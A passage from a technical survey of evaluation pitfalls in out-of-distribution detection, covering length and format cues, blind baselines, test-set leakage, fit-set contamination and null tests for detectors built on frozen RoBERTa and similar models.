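Many reviews and posts are long enough to reach the 256-token limit, so length should be a much weaker cue on this pair of datasets, yet the detector's AUROC was still about 0.99. If length explains why the score is lower here than on the other datasets, it accounts for only about 0.01 of their AUROC.

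The test with IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD compares whole film reviews with single sentences from reviews. The usual release of SST-2 is also in lower case with spaces around punctuation, while IMDB keeps its capitals and some web formatting. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.996. Since both datasets are about films, much of this separation probably comes from length, format or style, which frozen RoBERTa's vectors evidently encode.

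But they don't guarantee a perfect score. The nearest-neighbour score accepted about a fifth of the SST-2 sentences. If length dominated the vectors, this should have been one of the easiest pairs for either score.

Liu and colleagues' tests of frozen LLaMA models, with SST-2 as the ID data, are close to the swap described above. The OOD data included newsgroup posts, which are much longer than SST-2 sentences, and trivia questions and image captions, which are about the same length.

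If the single figure reported for each model and score is a plain average over the six OOD datasets, the lowest AUROC of 0.990 means that no dataset scored below $6 \times 0.990 - 5 = 0.94$. In that case, the short questions and captions must have been easy to detect without much help from length. The long posts can't have looked too normal either, though LLaMA's vectors come from the last token, so the argument about averaging over tokens needn't apply to them.

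The results for frozen RoBERTa-large are less reassuring. It did worse with SST-2 as ID than with 20 Newsgroups, and by the same calculation its cosine AUROC of 0.919 is consistent with a result as low as 0.51 on one OOD dataset. The long newsgroup posts may have given this model a length or format cue that SST-2 doesn't provide. But a single sentence contains less information about its source than a long post, so detection could get harder even for a model that ignores length.

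A search found no study that repeats the 20 Newsgroups test with texts of matched length or measures how much frozen RoBERTa's detection scores depend on length. A simple first step would be to train a linear model to predict each text's token count from its frozen vector. Accurate predictions would show that the vectors contain information about length, but not that the detector relies on it.

### How well can a classifier do without the model?

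A blind baseline is a simple classifier that doesn't use the model being tested. If it can separate the datasets using only length, dates or word counts, a high score from the model isn't evidence that the model detects anything more sophisticated.

Blind baselines have already overturned results in the neighbouring field of membership inference, where researchers try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. To evaluate their methods, called attacks, they need texts that the model was trained on (members) and comparable texts that it wasn't (non-members). Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets built for this purpose and found that the members and non-members differed in ways unrelated to the model.

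Three methods classify texts as members or non-members of a language model's training data. The first extracts dates from a text and calls it a member if none falls after a cutoff. The second trains a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. The third searches for rare words or phrases that appear much more often in members than in non-members. The trained classifiers were tested on texts held out from their own training.

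The table compares these methods with the best published attack on each dataset. Values are percentages. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
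| arXiv, all months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8 | 55.1 |

The blind baseline beat the best attack on every dataset, though by less than one percentage point on three of them. In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking the dates alone found 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did, and the bag-of-words classifier found 94.7%.

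Some carefully constructed datasets still contained differences that revealed membership. One arXiv dataset compares papers from February and March 2023 to keep the dates close, but the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker for a conference with a March deadline. LAION-MI, a set of image captions, uses members and non-members selected to be hard to tell apart on average, but unusual characters still identified some of the members.

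Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations can't show whether the attacks detect membership, but they do not prove that the attacks rely on dates or word choice. An attack could extract real information from the model and still do worse than a blind classifier, because the date is such a strong clue.

The lesson carries over to OOD detection, except that ID and OOD texts are supposed to differ. Members and non-members should differ only in whether the model saw them, so any other difference is a flaw in the test. If word counts perfectly separate newsgroup posts from film reviews, the OOD test is still valid, and someone who only wants to keep film reviews out of a newsgroup classifier could just use word counts. But the finding would limit what we can conclude about the language model from a perfect score, since word counts alone could achieve it.

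A bag-of-words classifier usually trains on labelled ID and OOD examples, whereas a zero-shot detector gets only ID examples. The classifier can therefore show that a cue separates the two groups, but a zero-shot detector might be unable to pick out that cue. To test whether ID examples alone are enough to exploit it, the baseline should also use only the fit set.

Zhang and colleagues tested spam detection on the LingSpam collection of e-mails. Naive Bayes and logistic regression, two simple methods that predate language models, both had an AUROC of 1.000 after training on labelled spam and legitimate messages. The likelihood ratio, which used a language model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, scored 0.967. Simple features can therefore separate this collection perfectly, though this doesn't show that the likelihood ratio is a poor method.

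### Surface cues in text benchmarks

In a recent audit, *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found very strong cues in some benchmarks meant to test whether language models recognise true answers. They trained a logistic regression, without using the question, on six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether the answer starts with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average token length and the variety of words.

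The style-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The detector reached 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.710 for word count alone, so other style features also contributed. It reached 0.715 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where negation was the most useful cue.

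Not every dataset had the problem. The AUROC was close to chance on BoolQ (0.525) and PIQA (0.509). Surface artefacts aren't inevitable in text data, and checking for them takes only a few minutes of computing.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that the negation cue is partly legitimate, because the correct reply to a misconception is often a denial. OOD detection has the same ambiguity. Short, informal sentences without a greeting may be a surface feature of requests to an assistant, but they are also part of what makes a text a request.

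Word counts can also match a fine-tuned language model's perfect score. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained classifiers on ISOT, a collection of real and fake English news. A transformer reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.000, but so did two simple classifiers based on weighted word counts. All the real articles came from Reuters and the fake ones from a set of flagged websites, so house style may be enough to tell them apart.

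Image benchmarks had a comparable problem. Some widely used OOD sets consisted of photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The resizing method left jagged edges and other artefacts that the ID images lacked, so a detector could succeed by relying on those artefacts. Other researchers later rebuilt the sets with smoother resizing to remove this cue.

### Measuring the cue

For 20 Newsgroups, the simplest blind baseline uses only the number of tokens. To stay within the zero-shot rules, it can compute the average log length $m$ of the fit set and score each text with $T$ tokens by how close it comes to that average:

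$$S_{\text{len}}(x) = -\lvert \log T - m \rvert$$

A second version can rank texts by length, using the labels to choose whether longer or shorter texts count as out-of-distribution. That would be unfair as a detector, but it shows how much of the separation length could provide. The experimenter should run both versions on the truncated texts, because the model receives nothing after token 256.

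A bag-of-words version of the nearest-neighbour detector is almost as easy. It replaces each RoBERTa vector with a list of word counts, gives less weight to words that are common across texts, and finds the most similar text in the fit set. Everything else, including the test texts and the AUROC calculation, stays the same. If this detector also reaches 1.000, the benchmark can't show any advantage from pre-training. If it reaches only 0.95, RoBERTa's vectors contain something useful that this way of comparing word counts misses.

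An encoder with random weights gives an even closer comparison. The experimenter keeps RoBERTa's architecture and tokenizer but replaces the trained weights with random ones, then runs the same detector. Attention then spreads almost evenly across the text, so the output is roughly a blend of random vectors for the words and positions. It reflects which words occur and how many there are, but not what they mean or how people use them.

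If an encoder with random weights also scored near-perfectly, that would show that pre-training isn't necessary on that pair of datasets. A much lower score would show that pre-training helps, though the trained model could still be recognising style rather than subject. Random weights vary between draws, so the score should be an average over several. This baseline would also help interpret Aharoni and Goldberg's domain clusters.

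### Removing the cue

A strong blind baseline shows only that a cue could explain the detector's score. Testing whether the detector relies on that cue requires removing it and rerunning the detector.

In one dataset from Haroon's study of fake news in Urdu, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35, so a classifier could have used length to tell them apart. But when Haroon cut every article to at most 50 words and retrained, the F1 score fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The classifier evidently didn't need the full difference in length to do well.

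Cutting the articles to 50 words must still have left some difference in length, because most real articles were already shorter than that and many of the fake ones would have ended up at exactly 50. A stricter test would cut every article to 20 words and drop any that were shorter.

Cutting every text to 20 tokens, and leaving out shorter ones, gives SST-2 sentences and 20 Newsgroups posts the same length. The fit set needs the same treatment, because otherwise the shortened in-distribution posts would look unusual too. If the posts still have their headers, the first 20 tokens may be mostly an e-mail address and a subject line, which would strengthen the format cue. Taking the 20 tokens from a random point in the body of each text avoids this.

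Padding can leak length through a programming error. Software that processes several texts at once fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the model should ignore. If the code includes them when averaging, a 20-token text padded to 256 tokens gets a vector averaged over 92% padding. For a model like LLaMA, faulty code may take the vector of a padding token instead of the last real token. A quick test is to embed the same short text once by itself and once in a batch with a long one. The two vectors should be practically identical.

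Length matching keeps the texts intact. The experimenter sorts the test texts into narrow bands by number of tokens and draws equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each band. A quicker version reuses existing detection scores and computes AUROC only from pairs of ID and OOD texts of similar length. If the score depends only on length, this AUROC should fall to about 0.5. Matching only the average length isn't enough, since two datasets with the same average can have different proportions of very short and very long texts.

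Matching texts by length makes the results harder to interpret when the datasets' lengths barely overlap. The only newsgroup posts as short as an SST-2 sentence may be brief replies, such as thanks or agreement, that contain little information about their topic. A lower AUROC on these posts could reflect that lack of information rather than the loss of the length cue. Another check is to join several SST-2 sentences into a text as long as a post, although the result will be less coherent than a real review.

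Removing format means deleting or standardising whatever marks a text's source without being part of its message. This includes headers, signatures, e-mail addresses and quoted lines in newsgroup posts, HTML tags in IMDB, and unusual spacing in SST-2. Converting everything to lower case removes differences in capitalisation. Each MNLI and RTE example has two parts, and if the code joins them with separator tokens that other datasets lack, those tokens alone could identify the source.

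Namjoo and colleagues propose a more automatic method, Audit-Prune. It repeatedly removes the pair of answers that contributes most to the surface difference, retrains the six-feature classifier, and stops when the AUROC falls below a chosen limit. It then puts back any pairs that don't push the AUROC over the limit. On TruthfulQA this kept 476 of 790 pairs and reduced the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. An experimenter could adapt the method to ID and OOD texts, which don't come in pairs, by dropping the individual texts that a classifier based on length and format identifies most easily. The method removes only the cues its features measure, and it may leave an unrepresentative sample.

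Removing one cue at a time can make each one look unimportant, because cues overlap. If headers and length each identify newsgroup posts, a detector may still score 1.000 after either one is removed. The experimenter should also remove both together, and apply every change to the fit set as well as the test texts.

Vocabulary is the hardest cue to remove because it also carries meaning. A post about hockey contains words like "goalie" and "playoff", and replacing them would remove the subject too. Length and formatting can be equalised while leaving most of the meaning intact. A detector that passes all the other controls could therefore still be relying almost entirely on the typical vocabulary of newsgroups.

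## Could the evaluation itself give the answer away?

An AUROC of 1.000 can also come from a mistake in the test. In label leakage, information about which inputs are OOD reaches the detector through the code, the data splits or the choice of settings. The best-documented mistakes, however, make the detector look worse.

| Mistake | Usual effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Choosing the layer, $k$, score or sign by its result on the OOD test set | Rises or stays the same |
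| Choosing which dimensions to keep from the pooled ID and OOD test inputs | Can rise |
| Computing the detector's mean and covariance from the pooled test inputs | Falls |
| Scoring ID texts that are also in the fit set | Rises, to 1 for nearest neighbour with $k=1$ |
| Leaving near copies of ID test texts in the fit set | Rises |
| Using scores that depend on the batch, with ID and OOD inputs in separate batches | Can rise sharply |
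| Naming the OOD classes in a prompt or label list | Rises |
| Leaving the OOD class in the fit set | Falls |
| Leaving ID content among the OOD test inputs | Falls |

### Scoring texts from the fit set

For a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$, the worst mistake is to score ID texts that are also in the fit set, because the closest vector to each of these texts is its own, at a distance of zero.

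Suppose three ID texts lie 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 from their nearest neighbours in the fit set, and three OOD texts lie 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45 from theirs. The ID text is closer in four of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. If the same three ID texts are also in the fit set, their distances all become zero. The ID text is then closer in all nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of 0, although the texts and the model are the same.

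If only a share $f$ of the scored ID texts is in the fit set, and the detector would get an AUROC of $a$ on the rest, the result is

$$\text{AUROC} = f + (1-f)\,a$$

With half the texts in the fit set, a detector that guesses at random on the others would score 0.75.

The problem nearly disappears at $k=2$. An ID text's own vector counts as its first neighbour, so the detector uses the distance to the nearest other text. For an OOD text, it uses the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, which leaves the ID texts only a small advantage. A sharp fall in AUROC between $k=1$ and $k=2$ is therefore a warning sign, as is a large group of ID texts with distances of almost exactly zero.

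The Mahalanobis score is less sensitive, because one text has little influence on a mean and covariance computed from thousands. But the effect adds up over many dimensions. With a single class mean, the average squared distance of the $N$ texts in the fit set is exactly $d$, the number of dimensions. If the vectors are Gaussian, a new text from the same distribution has an expected squared distance of

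$$\frac{(N+1)\,d}{N-d-2}$$

With the 11,314 training posts of 20 Newsgroups and RoBERTa-base's 768 dimensions, the average distance is about 824 for new texts and 768 for texts in the fit set. Distances in each group vary by about 40, so the score would separate training posts from new posts of the same kind with an AUROC of about 0.83.

Near copies cause a milder version of the same problem. A newsgroup reply often quotes the post it answers, so a test post can have a very close neighbour in the fit set even if no post appears twice. This matters less for a detector used on a live newsgroup, which would also receive replies to posts in its fit set. But a detector used on posts from new discussions would score better in the test than in practice.

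### Which ID texts did Uppaal and colleagues score?

Uppaal and colleagues don't make clear which ID texts the detector scored. In their appendix, they write that they use the training splits of 20 Newsgroups and IMDB for ID data and test splits for OOD data. That describes the texts used to fit the detector, but not necessarily the ID texts it scored. Their formula for separability refers to an ID test set, and they list 5,532 test posts for 20 Newsgroups, so they probably scored those. The data-loading code in their public repository should show which texts they used.

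The reported results rule out the worst case, in which every scored newsgroup post was also in the fit set. Nearest neighbour with $k=1$ would then have had an AUROC of 1.000 against IMDB too, unless some reviews were exact copies of posts, but it had 0.988. The FPR95 of 0.019 also shows that fewer than 95% of the scored posts had a distance of zero. Otherwise, the threshold would have been zero and the detector would have accepted no reviews.

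The leak would also have made the test within NewsCategory perfect, but nearest neighbour scored only 0.816 there. Assuming that the detector did at least as well as chance on texts outside the fit set, the formula above limits the overlap to

$$f \le \frac{0.816-0.5}{1-0.5} \approx 0.63$$

If the same code prepared both datasets and 63% of the scored newsgroup posts were in the fit set, the remaining 37% would still need an AUROC of at least 0.998 for the total to round to 1.000. So even a large partial overlap could not have raised a mediocre AUROC to 1.000.

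The Mahalanobis result on NewsCategory, 0.550, is much weaker evidence against a leak. A leak affects this score less as the fit set grows. With the 64,856 training items that Uppaal and colleagues list for NewsCategory, the Gaussian calculation gives an AUROC of only about 0.57 between old and new items of the same kind, which is compatible with the 0.550 result.

One more number points away from the training split. For the Mahalanobis score on NewsCategory, the area under the precision-recall curve for the ID class was 0.458. If a share $\pi$ of the scored texts is ID, this area can't be lower than

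$$1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

even when every OOD text ranks above every ID text. Scoring all 64,856 training items against the 17,968 test items would make $\pi$ about 0.78 and the minimum about 0.58. The detector therefore can't have scored those two groups in full. But Uppaal and colleagues don't give the number of items in the ID and OOD classes separately, so this doesn't rule out scoring part of the training split.

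The results for different values of $k$ are also reassuring. The frozen model's performance stayed strong well beyond $k=1$, whereas a score that depended on matching each text to itself would have fallen at $k=2$.

### Choosing settings by their test results

A detector has many settings, and an experimenter who tries them all on the test set and reports the best one has used the OOD labels to choose it. The size of the advantage depends on how much the settings' scores differ. If twenty settings all perform at chance, the best will score only slightly above 0.5 on a large test set. But LLaMA's embeddings gave 0.997 and its class probabilities gave 0.441, so the choice between them determines the result.

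Uppaal and colleagues compared values of $k$, layers, ways of combining token vectors and training temperatures on the same OOD datasets they used for their reported results. They mention a grid search for hyperparameters but don't describe any separate OOD data for making these choices.

The choice of layer affected the fine-tuned models' scores. For the ordinary classifier, using vectors from after the first layer of the classification head instead of before it lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC on RTE from 0.945 to 0.927. The temperature matters only in contrastive training, where it controls how strongly the loss pushes similar texts apart. Across ten temperatures, the nearest-neighbour AUROC on RTE ranged from 0.887 to 0.913. Some of that range is probably noise, since the temperature that gave 0.913 gave 0.923 in another run.

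Neither choice can have inflated the frozen model's score. The frozen model has no trained classification head and no contrastive temperature, so tuning on the test set would mostly have helped the models it beat. $k$ and the method of combining tokens do apply to it, but they made little difference on the pairs with perfect scores.

Choosing the sign of a score can have a much larger effect. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a score based on how far a text's vector moves when parts of the model are switched off. With SST-2 as ID and 20 Newsgroups as OOD, the score's AUROC averaged 0.192 over five runs and ranged from 0.054 to 0.471. Reversing the sign would raise the average to 0.808 and make the detector look useful, but knowing to reverse it requires the OOD labels. If the sign is reversed whenever the AUROC is below 0.5, no detector can score worse than chance.

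The choice of threshold can't inflate AUROC or FPR95, since neither uses OOD labels to set one. Picking the threshold with the best test-set accuracy does use those labels, so that accuracy overstates how well the detector would do in practice. Setting the threshold from the fit set is a different mistake. With $k=1$, each text in the fit set is its own nearest neighbor at distance zero, so the threshold would be zero and the detector would flag every new text.

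### Test data in the statistics, the batch or the prompt

Fitting statistics on the test inputs can help or harm the detector. Suppose the ID texts have a variance of 0.01 along one direction and the OOD texts lie one unit away in that direction. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the variance is $0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26$.

An experimenter who uses principal component analysis to keep only directions with a variance above 0.1 would drop this direction if the analysis used ID texts alone. If the analysis used ID and OOD texts together, the OOD texts would raise the variance enough to keep the direction, and a detector then fitted on ID texts could separate ID from OOD texts almost perfectly.

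Computing the detector's own mean and covariance from the pool has the opposite effect. The mean then lies halfway between the groups, and a typical text from either group has a squared distance of about $0.25/0.26 \approx 0.96$ along this direction, so the detector can no longer tell the groups apart.

Batching could also give the answer away, because test code often loads one dataset at a time. If a detector's score depends on other inputs in the batch, and every batch is entirely ID or entirely OOD, each text's score draws on evidence from other texts with the same label. For example, if the scores are normally distributed and have an AUROC of 0.60, replacing each score with the average over a batch of 32 texts from the same dataset would raise the AUROC to about 0.92.

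RoBERTa processes each text separately, so its vectors shouldn't depend on the other texts in the batch. A padding error could make them do so, because a batch of short sentences contains less padding than a batch of newsgroup posts. Adaptive methods that update the model or the score during testing could also make scores depend on the batch. An experimenter can check by shuffling the ID and OOD texts together or processing them one at a time. The scores should stay the same apart from tiny numerical differences.

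Detectors that use written labels can leak in a more obvious way. Some compare an input with the names of the ID classes and with "negative labels", which describe things outside those classes. If the experimenter writes the negative labels after looking at the OOD test set, the detector only has to match each input to the right name. Prompting a model to classify a message as a newsgroup post or a film review has the same problem when the OOD texts are film reviews.

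The image detector in *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a language model to generate broader categories for the ID labels, along with descriptions of their backgrounds. Starting from the ID labels is fair, since anyone running the detector would have them. But experimenters would still have to avoid choosing among several generated lists based on their results on the OOD test set. The frozen RoBERTa detector uses no prompt or label names, so test results could not have leaked into it this way.

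### When the OOD class is still in the fit set

Fit-set contamination makes detection look worse. Balachandran found a case of it while testing a detector on Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents sorted into types such as memos, forms and résumés. The model was LayoutLMv3, which reads both the text and the layout of a page. The detector switched off 25 combinations of the model's attention heads, summarised the changes in 77 numbers and applied the Mahalanobis score to them.

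With memos as the OOD class, the AUROC was 0.326, so the detector usually ranked memos as more normal than the ID documents. Ordinary scores computed from the model's embeddings also did badly, with AUROCs of 0.555 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.634 for nearest neighbour. Yet a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples separated the two groups perfectly in all five runs.

The memos weren't new, because the model had been fine-tuned to recognise them and its training memos were still in the fit set. The detector correctly treated them as normal, but the test counted this as an error.

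Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. One was to keep the same model and fit set but replace the memos with advertisements, which the model had never trained on. This raised the AUROC to 0.936. The other, more thorough correction was to delete all memos, retrain the model and refit the detector. The AUROC on memos was then 0.911, and the embedding scores rose to 0.937 and 0.924.

| Memos as the OOD class | 77-number detector | Mahalanobis on embeddings | Nearest neighbour on embeddings | Supervised probe |
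|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and fit set | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Removed, model retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

This comparison changes both the model and the fit set, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each. Balachandran therefore ran a larger experiment that kept the model fixed. It used two image architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, each fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. In 20 settings, the class or group of classes labelled OOD remained in the fit set. Another 20 were identical except that the fit set excluded those classes. Twelve more used OOD images from a different dataset.

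The higher of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour AUROCs was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the leak and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. Since nothing else differed, including the class in the fit set caused the low scores.

Leaked classes should have an average AUROC of about 0.5. Suppose every class is in the fit set, all classes are the same size, and the experimenter labels each one OOD in turn. For any two classes A and B, the chance that A outscores B and the chance that B outscores A add to 1 (with ties split), so the AUROCs must average exactly 0.5. A compact class near the centre of the data will score below 0.5, and one at the edge will score above it. In Balachandran's 20 leaked settings, the values average 0.51. By this reasoning, the 0.326 on memos means that memos were more typical than the average Tobacco document, not that the detector had learned the task backwards.

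### A test for contamination

Balachandran turned this pattern into a test that flags a benchmark if the supervised probe has an AUROC of at least 0.95 while the better of the two unsupervised scores is below 0.65. The probe easily separates a class the model has trained on, even when a detector fitted on that class scores it as normal, whereas a new class that is hard to detect is often hard for the probe to separate too.

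In one example from 20 Newsgroups, Balachandran fine-tuned RoBERTa without the Macintosh hardware group and then used that group's posts as OOD data. The better unsupervised score was only 0.574, but the probe reached 0.910, so the test correctly did not flag a problem.

In the image experiment, the test caught 18 of the 20 leaks and cleared 31 of the 32 clean settings. If the settings were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 70% to 97% for leaks caught and 84% to 99% for clean settings cleared. The actual uncertainty is larger because all 52 settings share four models.

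Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat". Cats were in the fit set, but they lay at the edge of the in-distribution data in both architectures, so the detector scored them at 0.775 and 0.758, above the limit of 0.65.

The one false alarm for leakage came from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset. The probe scored 0.953 and the better detector 0.635, both very close to their limits. The detector treated the CIFAR-10 images as familiar because CIFAR-100's many narrow categories cover much of the same subject matter as CIFAR-10's ten broad ones. The same pair caused no alarm with the ViT model, where the detection score reached 0.919.

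Refitting the detector without the suspect class is a stronger check because it removes the suspected cause. If the class had leaked into the fit set, removing it should raise the score. A hard clean pair has no examples of the OOD class in its fit set, so there is nothing to remove. The refit would also have caught the two cases that the test missed, since removing cats raised the scores from 0.775 to 0.992 and from 0.758 to 0.995. Refitting requires no retraining and takes little computing time.

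The refit can still fail if the model's vectors don't separate the class from the others. When Balachandran used the 77-number summaries instead of embeddings, removing a class from the fit set often left detection poor, and the test wrongly flagged three of five clean settings. A frozen language model could have the same problem, because its vectors for different newsgroups overlap heavily. A clear rise in detection after the refit is good evidence of contamination, but the fit set could be contaminated even without one.

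The evidence on real leaks is also limited. The memo case is the only leak Balachandran didn't plant, and with ordinary embeddings the test flagged it in only two of five runs. All eleven clean settings with text or documents passed, but the text experiments include no leaked version for comparison. The work is also a single-author preprint.

Balachandran also applied the test to 24 standard pairs of image datasets. It flagged none of the 18 far-OOD pairs and one of the six closer pairs, again for the ResNet with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. This is expected, because OOD inputs from a separate dataset are normally not in the fit set.

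Fit-set contamination cannot explain frozen RoBERTa's perfect scores. If the fit set had contained review sentences, they would have looked more normal and the AUROC would have fallen. Contamination could explain poor results within a single dataset, but it is unlikely to explain those on NewsCategory. Uppaal and colleagues describe separate ID and OOD classes, and the nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.816 is well above the roughly 0.5 usually expected if the OOD classes had leaked into the fit set.

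### Classes that overlap without a leak

A new class can also score below 0.5 when the fit set is clean. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied image benchmarks in which each class in turn serves as the anomaly and the detector is fitted on the others. Some classes scored well above 0.5 and others well below it, with the same detector and the same sign.

They measured how much the classes overlap by checking each image's $k$ nearest neighbours:

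$$\ell_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of image $i$, and $y_i$ is its class. If seven of an image's ten neighbours belong to other classes, its value is 0.7. They average this value over all images and call the result neighbourhood class leakage. The name is confusing because the quantity measures overlap between classes, not information reaching the detector.

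The experiments used three datasets with ten classes each, represented either as raw pixels or as compressed codes from a small neural network. The table gives the share of AUROCs below 0.5, averaged over three detectors.

| Dataset | Representation | Neighbourhood class leakage | Share of AUROCs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.243 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Compressed codes | 0.235 | 0.23 |
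| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.761 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed codes | 0.789 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.782 | 0.43 |
| Imagenette | Compressed codes | 0.836 | 0.50 |

If ten equal classes had no structure, about 90% of an image's neighbours would belong to other classes, so the values for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are high. The argument about leaked classes helps explain the last column. If other classes already cover the region where the new class lies, leaving the new class out of the fit set hardly changes the scores. The AUROCs then average about 0.5, and roughly half fall below that.

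The measure clearly separates Fashion-MNIST from the other two datasets, but it is less reliable for finer comparisons. Switching Fashion-MNIST from pixels to compressed codes slightly lowered the leakage, while the share of AUROCs below 0.5 rose from 0.03 to 0.23.

Ascárate and colleagues argue that reversing the sign doesn't fix such a benchmark, because the correct sign differs between classes and someone running a detector doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar class will appear. A more complex detector could score above 0.5 on every labelled split by exploiting quirks of each class, but this wouldn't show that it can recognise unfamiliar inputs in general.

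Balachandran compared how well this overlap measure and the probe-based test told leaked settings from clean ones across the 52 image settings. The probe-based test had an AUROC of 0.995, and the overlap measure had 0.52. The comparison wasn't fair, though, because the overlap measure uses only the test images and their labels, not the fit set. It therefore gives the same value for each leaked setting and its matched control, and Ascárate and colleagues didn't design it to tell them apart.

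Neither problem would produce a near-perfect score. The overlap measure would be more useful for examining the frozen model's poor result within NewsCategory, where it would show whether items from different HuffPost sections are mixed in RoBERTa's vectors. Ascárate and colleagues tested only images.

### ID content in the OOD test set

The OOD test set can also contain inputs that belong to the ID classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used as OOD for ImageNet. In Places, 59.5% of the images showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as did 57.0% in Species. In two other datasets, the figures were only 2.5% and 4.9%.

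Some of the overlap came from the labels. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". Other images happened to contain an ID object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

If a share $q$ of the OOD inputs is really ID, as these images are, and the detector treats them like any other ID input, its AUROC can be at most $1 - q/2$. For Places, where $q = 0.595$, even a detector that made no real mistakes could not get an AUROC above about 0.70 or an FPR95 below $0.95 \times 0.595 \approx 0.57$.

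The errors can also penalise better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a fruit bat with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A strong model recognised the oranges and its confidence was counted as an error, while a weaker model got credit for flagging the image because it had low confidence. After they removed the ID images from Species, the false-positive rate fell by 25.6% for maximum softmax probability and 33.2% for Mahalanobis. They then built a replacement dataset, NINCO, with 5,879 images that they checked one by one.

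Text datasets could have similar errors, for instance if a news item would fit in one of the newsgroups. But an AUROC that rounds to 1.000 is evidence that the detector found almost no ID-like texts in the OOD set. For the score to be that high, $q$ can't be above about 0.001, which allows at most one or two such texts among the 1,821 SST-2 sentences.

### Two random halves of one dataset

A null test checks the whole procedure on data with nothing to detect. The experimenter splits 20 Newsgroups at random into two halves, labels one half ID and the other OOD, and runs the usual code. Since both halves come from the same distribution, the AUROC should be about 0.5.

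The code should treat the halves as two separate datasets, making its own fit and test sets from the first half and loading the second through the same path as SST-2 or IMDB. If the code scores ID texts that are also in the fit set, nearest neighbour with $k=1$ will give an AUROC of about 1.000, even though the halves differ only by chance. Drawing both the ID and OOD test texts from the fit set would hide the problem, because every distance would be zero and every pair would be tied.

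The result won't be exactly 0.5. With $n$ ID and $m$ OOD texts, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}}$$

With 2,000 texts on each side, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.009, so about 95% of random splits should give a value between 0.48 and 0.52. Repeating the test with several splits makes a small bias easier to see. The experimenter should also repeat any search over layers, values of $k$ or signs on these splits, to see how far above 0.5 the search can push a score when there is no real difference.

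A result near 0.5 doesn't rule out every mistake. It can miss a prompt that reveals class names, because the two halves have none, and it can miss the effect of near copies of posts, because they are equally likely to fall in either half. Averaging scores over separate batches makes the result vary more from split to split but doesn't consistently raise or lower it, so shuffling the batches is the better check for this batching problem.

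Planting a leak on purpose is also a useful check on the code. If the experimenter replaces half of the scored ID texts with texts from the fit set, the nearest-neighbour AUROC with $k=1$ should rise from about 0.5 to about 0.75. If it doesn't, the code isn't working as intended, and the earlier result of 0.5 can't be trusted.

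## Does the detector recognise new content or only a new source?

If the evaluation has no leak and an AUROC of 1.000 reflects a real difference between the ID and OOD texts, the score is enough to show that the detector can tell these two datasets apart. A stronger claim, that the detector recognises unfamiliar domains in general, would need results on many pairs of datasets that weren't chosen for being easy. The strongest claim is that it recognises unfamiliar content within a familiar domain, such as the first posts about a new disease in a medical newsgroup.

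A test between unrelated datasets can't support the claim that the detector recognises new content, because the source changes too. Several experiments have tried to change either the content or the source while holding the other fixed.

### Separating the two in text

Arora and colleagues compared two scores on 14 pairs of English datasets in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. One was the maximum softmax probability of RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned to classify the ID texts. The other was the likelihood per token under GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on the same texts. (They call this perplexity, although their formula gives the inverse of the usual quantity.)

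They expected the classifier's confidence to ignore background features. If a text's semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$ are independent, and $y$ is its label, then

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\phi_b(x))\,p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)\;\propto\;p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)$$

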